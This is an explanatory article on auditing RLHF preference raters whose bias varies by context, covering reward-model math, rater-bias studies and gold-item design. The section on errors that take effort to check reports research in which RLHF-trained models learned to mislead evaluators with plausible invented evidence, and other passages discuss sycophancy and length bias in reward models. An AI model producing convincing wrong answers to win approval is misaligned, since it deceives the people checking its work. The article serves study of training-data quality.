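# Auditing human preference raters whose bias varies with context

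## Preference labels, rater bias and checks against known answers

Developers train AI assistants partly on human judgements. A person, called a rater, reads a prompt and two answers to it, then records which answer is better. This record is a preference label. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such labels to score any answer, and developers use the scores to train the assistant further. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) traces its popularity to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, who used it on simulated robots and Atari games. Paid raters still do this work for current models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers.

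A mistake in the labels can end up in the assistant's behaviour, so a project that pays for labels needs some way to check them. The obvious check is to compare a sample of labels with trusted answers and report the share that match. But a group of raters can judge nearly everything well and still choose wrongly, in the same direction, on one topic or one style of answer, and an average conceals this. Topic and style are examples of context, which here means any recorded feature of the work that may affect judgement, including answer length, time in the session and rating conditions. Auditing raters for these errors is hard mainly because expert time is scarce, and the checks typically cover a few per cent of the labels or less.

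### From a comparison to a score

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a kind of interface in which a rater converses with the model, receives two possible answers and marks a preference on a scale. A five-point scale has a tie in the middle. An early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale, which does not allow ties. Before training, developers usually discard the strength of the preference and record only which answer was chosen and which was rejected. The chosen answer may still be wrong, because the rater has judged only that it is better than the other.

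Most reward models turn these records into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving scores from paired comparisons. Write $r(x, A)$ for the score of answer $A$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

This is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the lead matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing.

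For each label, the reward model scores both answers, and the formula gives the probability of the choice the rater made. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, which pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. The push is proportional to the probability the model had assigned to the opposite choice, so a label the model gave a 10% probability pushes nine times as hard as one it gave 90%. If many raters judge the same pair and 53% of them choose $A$, the pushes balance when the formula also gives $A$ a 53% chance, which happens when $A$'s score leads by log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. The fitted scores therefore reproduce how often raters chose $A$, regardless of whether $A$ was right.

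*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences and adds that it involves no claim that human values are literally a single number. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), a large body of work shows that the fit recovers the true scores when the data really follow the Bradley–Terry model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the conditions this requires and notes that they are often violated in practice. One condition is that preferences are independent across pairs, with no effects of the individual annotator. A rater whose judgement shifts with the topic violates this condition.

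### Random error, constant bias and context-dependent bias

Three invented cases show how differently rater errors can affect the results when there are many labels. In each case, a project collects equal numbers of comparisons on cooking and medicine. Every comparison pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, and in half the comparisons on each topic the incorrect answer sounds more confident. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. The table gives the chance that a single rater picks the correct answer. Its last column gives the share of comparisons that a majority vote would get right if the number of independent raters grew without limit.

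| | Cooking, correct answer sounds surer | Cooking, wrong answer sounds surer | Medicine, correct answer sounds surer | Medicine, wrong answer sounds surer | Average accuracy | Vote of very many raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Constant bias | 95% | 45% | 95% | 45% | 70% | 50% |
| Context-dependent bias | 70% | 70% | 95% | 45% | 70% | 75% |

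The average accuracy is the same in all three rows. What a larger number of labels does to each is very different.

Random error has no preferred direction. It comes from lapses of attention, misclicks and guesses. If eleven independent raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 92% of the time, and the majority of 101 such raters is almost never wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems* describes curves for voters who are right 50.5%, 51%, 55% and 60% of the time. In all four cases the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows, most slowly for the least accurate voters. Projects rarely buy a hundred labels for one comparison, but a reward model does some of the same averaging by fitting thousands of similar comparisons at once.

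*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple model of a rater who makes only random errors. The rater attends to each comparison with a fixed probability and otherwise flips a coin. If attentive raters would choose $A$ 90% of the time and the rater attends to 80% of comparisons, $A$ wins 82% of the labels. Its lead in score drops from 2.2 to 1.5, since coin flips weaken a preference but cannot reverse it. Experiments in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) are consistent with this. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, fell from 0.843 with clean training labels to 0.757 when half the labels were arbitrary, and came close to chance only when all of them were.

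Constant bias is a lean of the same strength everywhere. In the second row of the table, raters favour the surer-sounding answer on both topics, and where that answer is wrong they are right only 45% of the time. Voting makes this worse. A majority of 101 such raters picks the correct answer about 16% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost never does. The consolation is that a constant bias is easy to find, since a modest sample from any part of the work will contain it, and one correction can serve for the whole dataset. (A habit of marking everything a point too low is also constant, but it does no harm in a comparison, because it lowers both answers alike.)

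Context-dependent bias is a systematic error that pushes labels in a consistent direction, but only in some contexts. In the third row, the same raters are unbiased about cooking but favor confident answers about medicine. Collecting more labels does not remove the medical errors, just as it would not remove a constant bias. Unlike a constant bias, however, this one cannot be detected from a sample of cooking questions, and applying the same correction to every context would damage the cooking labels.

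Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, put this into a formula. Let $p_0$ be the probability of choosing one answer under ordinary conditions, $f$ the fraction of labels that raters make under distorting conditions, and $\delta(x)$ the shift those conditions cause on prompts of type $x$. The reward model then learns from

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\,\delta(x)$$

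The number of labels does not appear in the expression, so collecting more cannot shrink the last term. If a fifth of the labels carry a shift of 15 percentage points, a pair that should split 50–50 splits 53–47, which is the lead of 0.12 worked out above. That lead is small for one pair, but it recurs across a whole class of prompts, and the next stage of training can enlarge it. That stage trains the assistant against the reward model, usually with a penalty for straying from its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, a score shift of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, a shift of 0.12 multiplies the odds by about 3.3. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus on raters under psychological strain and offer the mechanism as a hypothesis with illustrative numbers, but the arithmetic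 holds for any cause of a one-sided shift.

Machine-learning papers tend to call this problem "instance-dependent noise". *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) contrasts it with the more convenient assumption that the error rate is uniform within each class, and calls learning under instance-dependent noise an open challenge. The term is broader than context-dependent bias because it also covers prompts on which raters disagree more but don't err in a common direction.

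### Why raters can agree and still be wrong

Projects often measure how frequently their raters agree because this requires no expert or known answers, but the agreement rate alone can't show whether raters are usually right or usually wrong. If two raters each independently have a 90% chance of picking the right answer in a comparison, they are both right or both wrong, and therefore agree, 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. They also agree 82% of the time if each independently has a 90% chance of picking the wrong answer.

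The idea that adding voters corrects individual mistakes goes back to Condorcet, who proved the first jury theorem in the eighteenth century. *Jury theorems* explains that the result requires voters to have independent chances of being right, and those chances to exceed one half. It also says that the popular conclusion that huge groups are infallible is incorrect in almost all real applications. Both premises are doubtful for preference raters. Raters read the same two answers, so a fluent falsehood that fools one non-specialist will probably fool others. They also work from the same instructions, often for the same vendor. Adding raters therefore brings the vote closer to the judgment that people like them tend to form from those shared materials, which is sometimes false.

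Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. In an example by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same cluster, and their labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has directly measured that correlation among preference raters, so the figure of 48 only illustrates how large the loss could be.

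A rater can also be consistent and wrong. Liu and colleagues propose showing raters some comparisons twice and counting how often the two labels match. This is an easy way to catch random labeling, but a rater who is always swayed by confident medical answers will be swayed both times and get a perfect score. Liu and colleagues' model also assumes that a rater's rate of attention is the same for every comparison, so it cannot represent a rater who is careful on one topic and careless on another.

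### Comparisons that have a correct answer

Accuracy is meaningful only where people can establish that one answer is better. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert contrasts tasks that have a notion of "correct", such as a mathematics problem or code that must pass a test, with questions such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. Factual claims and compliance with written rules can also be judged correct or incorrect. For example, if the prompt demands a reply in lower case, a few lines of code can check which answer complied.

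When raters judge poems, tone or questions that depend on values, a rater who disagrees with the expert may just have different taste. Counting the disagreement as an error would train raters to imitate the expert. Liu and colleagues consider this situation typical of preference work, where there is usually no "true label". Many comparisons involve both fact and taste. For example, one medical answer may be accurate but brusque, while the other is kind but wrong. A label for that pair can be right or wrong only if the project's instructions say which quality decides.

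### Gold items and audits

A project can check a rater's label against a trusted answer settled either before or after the rater labels the comparison. A gold item is a comparison whose correct answer the project settled in advance and then planted in the rater's ordinary work. In an audit, an expert independently judges a real comparison after the rater has labeled it. A rater's accuracy is the share of labels that match the gold or audited answer.

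A gold item is planted before labelling and can go to every rater on the project, so the expert time spent on it checks many raters, and all of them face the same test. But gold items measure performance only on what somebody thought to plant, and those items may be clearer than the real work or recognisable as tests. If the project planted none in medicine, the gold score does not measure performance there. An audit takes expert time for each comparison and usually tests a single label. However, it examines the real work, and raters cannot behave differently for it if the items to audit are chosen after they are labelled. A random audit also represents the whole dataset without anyone having to guess where the problems are, though a small one will include very few checks in any one context. Both methods rely on the expert's judgement, which may also be wrong.

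### Fifty raters and one bad category

The example from here on is an invented project in which 50 raters label 100,000 comparisons, 5,000 in each of 20 prompt categories. Each comparison gets one label, and each rater labels 2,000 comparisons, 100 from each category. Experts can determine the right answer to every comparison. The labels match expert judgement 87% of the time in 19 categories and 55% of the time in the other, which is slightly better than chance.

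Overall accuracy is (19 × 87% + 55%) / 20 = 85.4%. It would be 87% if the bad category matched the others, so the failure lowers accuracy by 1.6 points, and a project with a pass mark of 85% would accept the batch. Counting mistakes would not reveal the problem either, because only 2,250 of the 14,600 wrong labels are in the bad category, and the other 12,350 are scattered across the remaining categories. Ranking the raters would not help if all fifty share the weakness, because each would score about 85.4%.

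The 55% is ambiguous. Raters may split 55 to 45 in favour of the right answer on every comparison in the category. Each label would then be weak evidence for the right answer, and a majority vote of 101 raters would be right about 84% of the time. Or the raters might all choose correctly on 55% of the comparisons and all choose wrongly on the other 45%, because a confident tone or some other cue misleads them. In that case, more labels on the same comparison would only repeat the first, and the reward model would learn to score wrong answers high wherever the cue appears.

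## Where preference labels are known to go wrong

A project cannot test every context, so it needs a list of those most likely to mislead its raters. Published research contains many candidates. Some biases have appeared in controlled experiments on people, others have appeared only in reward models, and a few are hypotheses that nobody has tested. In most of the human experiments, participants were recruited online for a short session and scored answers or judged them right or wrong, so the results may not carry over exactly to raters who choose between two answers all day.

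### Confident tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority, then asked crowd workers to mark the errors in each answer. For each type of error, the researchers also checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves, as a stand-in for expert judgement. The table shows the share of answers in which each group reported a factual error, excluding refusals.

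| Tone of the answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where crowd workers found the fewest. Crowd workers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive ones. These figures are rough because the researchers marked 300 answers across five styles, or about 60 per style. By a simple calculation, the gap between the two groups' reported error rates is 17 percentage points larger for assertive answers than for cautious ones, with a margin of error of about 15 points. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased.

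Long words and technical terms did not have the same effect. The crowd's shortfall was 14 points for answers in complex language and 20 points for answers in simple language.

An ordinary attention check would probably have missed the problem, because people can notice an irrelevant answer and still not look up a date. In a companion experiment with similar participants, the researchers included answers to a different prompt, and raters scored these below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time.

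### Length, lists and flattery

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had 94 people rate pairs of answers to 100 prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. Some participants read the answers and others heard them in a synthetic voice. Longer answers got higher ratings in both groups, and the effect was about 40% larger for readers. The preference for longer answers could be a bias, or those answers could have been more useful.

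Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to separate the two explanations. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. People leaned slightly against the exaggerated version, with a mean correlation of −0.12 between the feature and their choice. Reward models leaned towards it, with a correlation of +0.36. A bias in a reward model is therefore weak evidence that the raters whose labels trained it have the same bias.

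The two findings on length are compatible. Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened answers with padding, whereas the long answers in the other experiment may have contained more information. Their participants also worked under conditions that encouraged unusual care, since each could judge at most three pairs per study and had to write a detailed reason for every choice. A rater on their thousandth comparison may skim, and long answers look thorough when skimmed.

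Lists are a clearer case. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 existing training comparisons and found that when only one answer had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. People also preferred lists in the controlled pairs, roughly as much as the reward models did. This preference may be reasonable, since lists are often easier to read. It is an error only when the formatting leads raters to choose a wrong answer.

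The evidence on flattery is mixed. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it 75–85% of the time. With 100 pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so we can't rule out a modest preference. The prompts were opinions with no correct answer, such as that modern art is lazy. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Sharma and colleagues, who analyzed existing preference data and found that annotators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

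*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia, 2026) suggests why an average might conceal the problem. A rater who shares the user's misconception may prefer the answer that repeats it, while a rater who knows better prefers the correction. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. This prediction is theoretical, and the paper does not measure it in raters. Broukhim and colleagues compared outside readers' ratings with those of the people who had the original conversations, and the averages differed by only 0.4 points. But they deliberately avoided controversial conversations, so the comparison is a weak test of the prediction. A proper test would use prompts that contain a factual mistake and record whether the rater believes it.

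*compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government platform for collecting preferences, lists an answer's opening words as a possible influence on votes and notes that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully. It does not measure either effect.

Length, tone and agreement with the user also tend to vary together. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that a penalty on length discourages hedging, and that reward models score unhedged answers as confident. A project that corrects only for length could therefore reward confidence instead. It should record all three features for every comparison, because otherwise it may mistake the effect of one for that of another.

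### Errors that take effort to check

Raters also miss errors because checking takes longer than they have. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 35 freelancers judged answers to questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They had three minutes per question, which is not enough to read the whole passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each computer program.

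The researchers compared a model's answers before and after RLHF on questions that both versions got wrong. On the reading task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after it. When the training used a more general reward model, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. On the programming task, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The evaluators did not put less effort into checking the trained model's answers. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

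The trained model's wrong answers were harder to catch because its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. Its programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied on running a few tests of their own, and incorrect programs often passed all of them.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. They also found that the reward model did not see the passage. A model trained this way can still learn to sound right, even though it cannot learn to answer correctly.

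Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full passages, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. The language model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had produced no improvement. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study.

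Their objection weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches assistants to mislead people, but it does not account for the evaluators' mistakes. Even before RLHF, the evaluators accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers on the reading task, although they had the passage in front of them. The experiment is good evidence that people under time pressure approve errors that take a lot of effort to check, and that some wrong answers are much more convincing than others. Evaluators' accuracy on one version of an assistant may not hold for the next, because training changes the answers.

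### How the question is put

The form of the question also affects the judgement. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and practising attorneys judged them in two ways. When the attorneys compared two documents directly, 66.9% of their judgements matched the intended order. When they scored documents against a detailed list of criteria, the figure was 54.2%, and the scoring took more than twice as long. These results favour direct comparison, at least for legal work, but they are also a reason for caution in audits, because about a third of the experts' direct comparisons went against the intended order.

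A small addition to the task can change what a score measures. Hosking and colleagues found that people who had just checked an answer for a list of errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than other people's scores did. Two batches of labels collected under different instructions may therefore differ even if the raters and answers are the same.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when their choices are swapped. Fifty people each made 20 comparisons. After four of these, the page that asked for a reason presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. People did not object in 91% of the 200 swaps, and many wrote a reason for preferring the answer they had rejected. Some may have noticed and said nothing, since 40% of participants showed some form of awareness during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards.

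This experiment shows that a written reason is poor evidence that a rater stands by a label. It does not show that the original choices were wrong, because the swap came after the person had chosen. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of comparisons. Many of these pairs were probably close, and small details of presentation can most easily affect the choice between close pairs.

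The order of the answers is one such detail. Broukhim and colleagues presented answers one after the other and varied which came first. Participants rated the second answer higher by an estimated 2.6 points out of 100, whether they were reading or listening. The effect is too small to reverse a strong preference, since the average gap between the two ratings was about 42 points when readers declared a winner. But order could decide a near tie, and a model whose answer always came second would have a small advantage across the whole dataset.

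### How many raters a reliable rating needs

The same experiment gives a rare estimate of how many raters it takes to get a stable result. Broukhim and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the answers themselves and not from differences between raters or chance. If $r$ is the value for a single rating, the value for the average of $k$ ratings is

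$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

For text, $r$ was 0.24. Averaging four ratings raises this to 0.56, and averaging nine raises it to 0.74. By the convention the researchers follow, three or four raters give moderate reliability, while about nine give good reliability for audio and nearly good for text. Projects that buy only one label per comparison get much less reliable data.

A shared bias can raise reliability. If every rater gives long answers five extra points, the formula counts those points as a difference between the answers. Results that are reliable under one condition may also differ from those under another. The readers and the listeners, with about nine raters per answer in each group, preferred the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts. They agreed more often where the winner was clear. A project that collects both text and audio labels should keep them separate until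 it has checked that they agree.

### How many wrong labels it takes to damage a reward model

These biases would matter less if a project could detect the damage they do to its reward model. To test this, Wu trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset after reversing a random share of the labels. The models then scored 8,552 other comparisons whose labels Wu had left unchanged. Wu measured pairwise accuracy, which is how often a model gave the chosen answer the higher score, and the chosen answer's average lead in score.

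Reversing 10% of the labels lowered pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The reward signal was far more sensitive, and real damage to it had begun while accuracy had barely moved. It halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for a small model and about 33% for a larger one.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains why. Suppose raters prefer the better answer 80% of the time, which gives it a lead of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If a share $s$ of the labels is reversed at random, the better answer wins

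$$p' = 0.8(1-s) + 0.2s$$

of them. At 10% reversals, it wins 74% of the labels and its lead is 1.05. At 22%, it wins 67% and its lead has fallen by half, to 0.69. The better answer remains ahead until half the labels are wrong, and pairwise accuracy counts only which answer is ahead.

Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had reward models trained with different shares of reversed labels pick the best. Models trained on more reversed labels made worse picks, as judged by a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, but the model's own score for its pick kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. The correlation between score and answer length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed, so random mistakes can produce a length bias that the raters never had.

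Concentrated errors can do more harm than scattered ones. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels, all from the closest pairs, the reward signal almost disappeared. Reversing the same number among the clearest pairs left it largely intact. Raters are also most likely to rely on tone, length or order when a pair is close.

A real project would have even less warning than Wu did, because it would usually test its reward model on held-out labels from the same raters. If those raters favour confident medical answers, the test labels will have the same bias, and the reward model will score better for learning it. Trusted test labels would help only a little in the invented project with 50 raters, because a reward model that got the whole bad category wrong would lose at most five points of overall accuracy.

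### The rater's condition

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that the psychological strain of seeing a lot of distressing material might lead raters to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. The strain might come from the preference task itself or from other work, such as labelling abusive content. Their paper contains no rater data. The evidence for such strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has shown that this strain changes preference labels.

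The paper's clustering example, in which 1,000 raters were worth about 48 independent ones, rests on a quantity called the design effect. It measures how much the overlap between raters inflates the uncertainty. For clusters of size $n$ (200 here) and a correlation $\rho$ (0.1 here) between labels from the same cluster,

$$D = 1 + (n-1)\rho = 1 + 199 \times 0.1 = 20.9$$

The 48 comes from dividing 1,000 by 20.9. If raters are split almost evenly between two answers, the clustered labels estimate the split to within about 14 percentage points, compared with about 3 for 1,000 independent labels.

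Hiring more people into the same five clusters hardly helps. A cluster of any size is worth at most $1/\rho$, or ten, independent raters, so five clusters are worth at most 50. Spreading the original 1,000 raters over 50 clusters of 20 works much better, because it lowers the design effect to 2.9 and makes the labels worth about 345 independent ones.

Neither change removes a bias that all the raters share. If strain has moved a 50–50 split to 53–47, a larger effective sample only narrows the uncertainty around 53. New clusters reduce the bias only if their raters are free of it or lean the other way.

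There is a little direct evidence on tiredness. Broukhim and colleagues found that average ratings stayed stable over 20 comparisons, even though participants sped up. At the average pace, 20 comparisons take about 26 minutes of reading or 45 minutes of listening, far less than a working day. Participants could also have become worse at telling good answers from bad ones without the average changing.

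Raters' attitudes to AI may also affect their labels. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people who corrected annotations suggested by an AI system. They had a weak tendency to under-report errors, which saved them work. People with more negative views of AI corrected more often, including when the suggestion was right. More than half of participants skipped the survey on attitudes, and the task was not a choice between two answers. The result is most relevant to projects that show raters a suggested label.

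### Contexts to test and the data they require

A record of answer features can show what raters like, but a project needs gold items or audits to tell whether the raters are wrong. The table is therefore for projects that have trusted answers for some comparisons in each context. It lists the other data they need to keep.

| Context | Evidence in human raters | Data to record |
|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | Moderate. Hosking and colleagues found more missed errors in assertive answers, but did not test preference labels | Assertiveness of each answer |
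| Length | Mixed. People rated longer answers higher, but did not favour padding | Word count of each answer |
| Lists | Moderate evidence that people like them; no evidence on whether they hide errors | Formatting of each answer |
| Agreement with the user | Mixed. Existing labels suggest a lean, but Bharadwaj and colleagues found none in controlled pairs | User's stated view, rater's own belief, whether the rater wrote the prompt |
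| Errors that are costly to check | Strong for missed errors under time limits; the effect of RLHF is in dispute | Time allowed and used, length of source material, version of the assistant |
| Order of answers | Moderate. Broukhim and colleagues found a small effect when answers appeared one after the other | Position of each answer |
| Text or audio | Moderate, from one experiment with 94 people | Format in which the rater received the answers |
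| Wording and form of the task | Moderate. Yang and colleagues found a large difference in legal work | Version of the instructions and interface |
| Opening words, careless reading | Proposed in *compar:IA*, without measurements | First sentence of each answer, time spent on each |
| Time in session | No change in average ratings over 20 comparisons; longer sessions untested | Time of each label, breaks, position in the session |
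| Strain from distressing material | Untested hypothesis from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk | Rater and vendor codes, previous tasks, recent share of distressing prompts |

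## Building check items that are certain, representative and hard to recognise

To test raters in the contexts listed above, a project needs comparisons whose right answers it already knows. The easiest checks to build detect only inattention, but a rater can also get a comparison wrong by misunderstanding the rules, or by judging badly despite reading carefully and knowing the rules.

### What a wrong answer means

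Survey researchers use instructed-response items, which tell people what to answer, such as "disagree" for the third option. In preference work, a line in the prompt can similarly tell the rater to choose the second answer. A rater who misses the line was probably skimming. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) cites Abbey and Meloy (2017), who found that combining several types of attention check makes researchers more likely to catch inattentive people. But attentive people can still misjudge answers, as Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers did when answers were assertive.

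A rule item tests whether the rater knows the project's instructions. If the instructions rank accuracy above politeness, the item can pair a curt, correct answer with a polite one that contains an obvious mistake. A rater who prefers the polite answer is probably applying a different rule and needs a clearer explanation of the instructions.

Exam boards commonly mix scripts that senior examiners have already scored into each examiner's ordinary pile. A preference project can do the same with real comparisons that experts have already judged. These items contain the distractions that raters face in their normal work, but they work as checks only if the experts judged them correctly.

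A check item with a planted error depends less on expert opinion. The writer copies a correct answer and changes one detail, such as a dose or a date, to make the copy wrong. Writing two versions of the item can also separate bias from difficulty. Suppose one medical answer gives the right dose and the other the wrong one. In version A the wrong answer sounds more confident, and in version B the right answer does. Each rater sees only one version. If 45% of raters get version A right and 95% get version B right, the difference comes from tone, because the medical question is the same.

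| Item | What a wrong answer suggests | What the item misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed response | Inattention | Errors by people who read carefully | Almost none |
| Rule item | Misunderstood instructions | Errors that raters do not notice | One or more items per rule |
| Real comparison that experts have judged | Poor or biased judgement, or inattention | Contexts the experts did not cover | Expert time for every item |
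| Planted error in two versions | Bias, if raters do worse on one version | Natural errors that are subtler than the planted one | Writing and checking both versions |
| Comparison on which a reward model is sure | Mostly inattention or misunderstood instructions | Contexts where the model is unsure or biased | Computing time and expert review |

Check items that are easy to build help to interpret the ones that take more work. A rater who fails both instructed responses and planted errors was probably not reading, while one who fails only when the wrong answer sounds confident probably has a bias.

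### Golden questions

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cheap way to find gold items in preference data. Its two criteria are that the answer should be certain and that the item should have the same format as ordinary work.

The model of a coin-flipping rater from the opening section shows why certainty matters. If the rater attends with probability $\eta$, and attentive people choose the listed answer with probability $p$, the rater passes with probability

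$$\eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

When $p$ is 1, an attentive rater always passes and a guesser passes half the time, but when $p$ is 0.5, everyone passes half the time regardless of attention. Gold items need a format similar to that of the other items because a rater who can recognise them can make an effort only on those.

The selection algorithm has three steps. A trained reward model estimates the probability $\hat{P}$ that people would prefer the first answer in each comparison. The program then computes a certainty score,

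$$c = \left|\hat{P} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

and picks the comparisons with the highest scores. This score is the model's estimate of how much difference attention makes to the pass rate. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that experts then filter the candidates.

One check of the method compared a public reward model's choices with the existing labels in six preference datasets. In most of the datasets, the model's choices matched the labels more than 90% of the time on the tenth of comparisons where it was most certain. Two other reward models showed a similar pattern.

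They then ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a platform that recruits participants for online research. Each person chose the safer answer in nine comparisons, two of which were gold. Half the participants got ordinary-looking gold items from the algorithm. The other half got the same two comparisons with an added sentence that told them which answer to select. Anyone who got both gold items right received a bonus worth half the base payment. The table gives participants' accuracy on the seven comparisons that were not gold.

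| Type of gold item | Passed both | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the algorithm | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both types of item separated better raters from worse ones, and the algorithm's items separated them more. But the 4-point advantage is weak evidence. With 45 people in each group and seven ordinary comparisons per person, a simple calculation puts its margin of error at 10 points or more. The instructed items may also have misclassified some careful people. The researchers assigned the required answer at random, so raters could be told to select the less safe answer, and some may have refused.

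The ordinary comparisons were also unusually clear, because the researchers kept only those on which a reward model gave the dataset's preferred answer a probability above 90%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether gold items predict accuracy on hard comparisons, where bias does the most harm.

### Why more gold items help less when raters adjust

Liu, Cai and colleagues also studied what happens when raters know that their pay depends on gold items. In their model, the company cannot see a rater's effort, so it estimates effort from the rater's answers to $n$ gold items and pays a bonus if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The rater dislikes both effort and risk and chooses the level of effort that suits them best.

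If a rater's effort is constant and above the bar, the risk of failing falls exponentially as the company adds gold items. Suppose each item measures effort with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, and the rater works 0.2 above the bar. With 100 items, the average has a standard error of 0.1, so the rater is two standard errors above the bar and fails 2.3% of the time. With 400 items, the rater is four standard errors above the bar and fails 0.003% of the time.

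A rater who responds to incentives would notice that 400 items make the bonus almost certain, and would ease off. Let $\theta$ be the rater's effort, $\tau$ the bar, $W$ the value of the bonus and $c$ the cost of one more unit of effort. The rater's lead, in standard errors, is $k = \sqrt{n}(\theta - \tau)$. The rater adds effort until the expected gain from a little more equals its cost:

$$W\sqrt{n}\,\varphi(k) = c$$

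Here $\varphi$ is the height of the normal bell curve. The curve falls so steeply that $k$ grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{\log n}$. For large $k$, the chance of failing is about $\varphi(k)/k$, which gives

$$P(\text{fail}) \approx \frac{c}{W\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

If $c$ and $W$ stay the same, a rater who prefers a lead of 0.20 with 100 items will cut it to about 0.12 with 400. The failure rate then drops from 2.3% to 1.0%, whereas it would drop to 0.003% if the rater kept the lead at 0.20.

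Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the rate of $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ holds for a broad family of statistical models. They also prove that, in the worst case, no contract that pays a bonus for clearing a bar can do better while keeping effort at the level the company wants. These failures cost the company money because a risk-averse rater demands higher pay to accept them. The company's shortfall, compared with what it would get if it could observe effort, shrinks at the same slow rate.

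If the company instead pays a small amount for each gold answer, the shortfall shrinks faster, at a rate of $1/n$, but the company has less control over how hard the rater works.

This theory is about effort, and it assumes that raters try equally hard on gold items and ordinary work. A biased rater may already be trying hard. A bonus might persuade them to look up a dose, but only if they have time and suspect the dose is wrong.

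### The contexts that certainty leaves out

Comparisons with certain answers tend to be easy, so a check set chosen for certainty can miss the contexts where raters are biased. The invented project's bad category shows two ways this can happen, one for each explanation of its 55% accuracy. Suppose the reward model learned from the project's own labels.

If raters split 55 to 45 on every comparison in the category, the model's certainty score there is only about 0.05, compared with about 0.37 in a category where they split 87 to 13. The algorithm would choose no check items from the bad category, so the gold scores would look fine.

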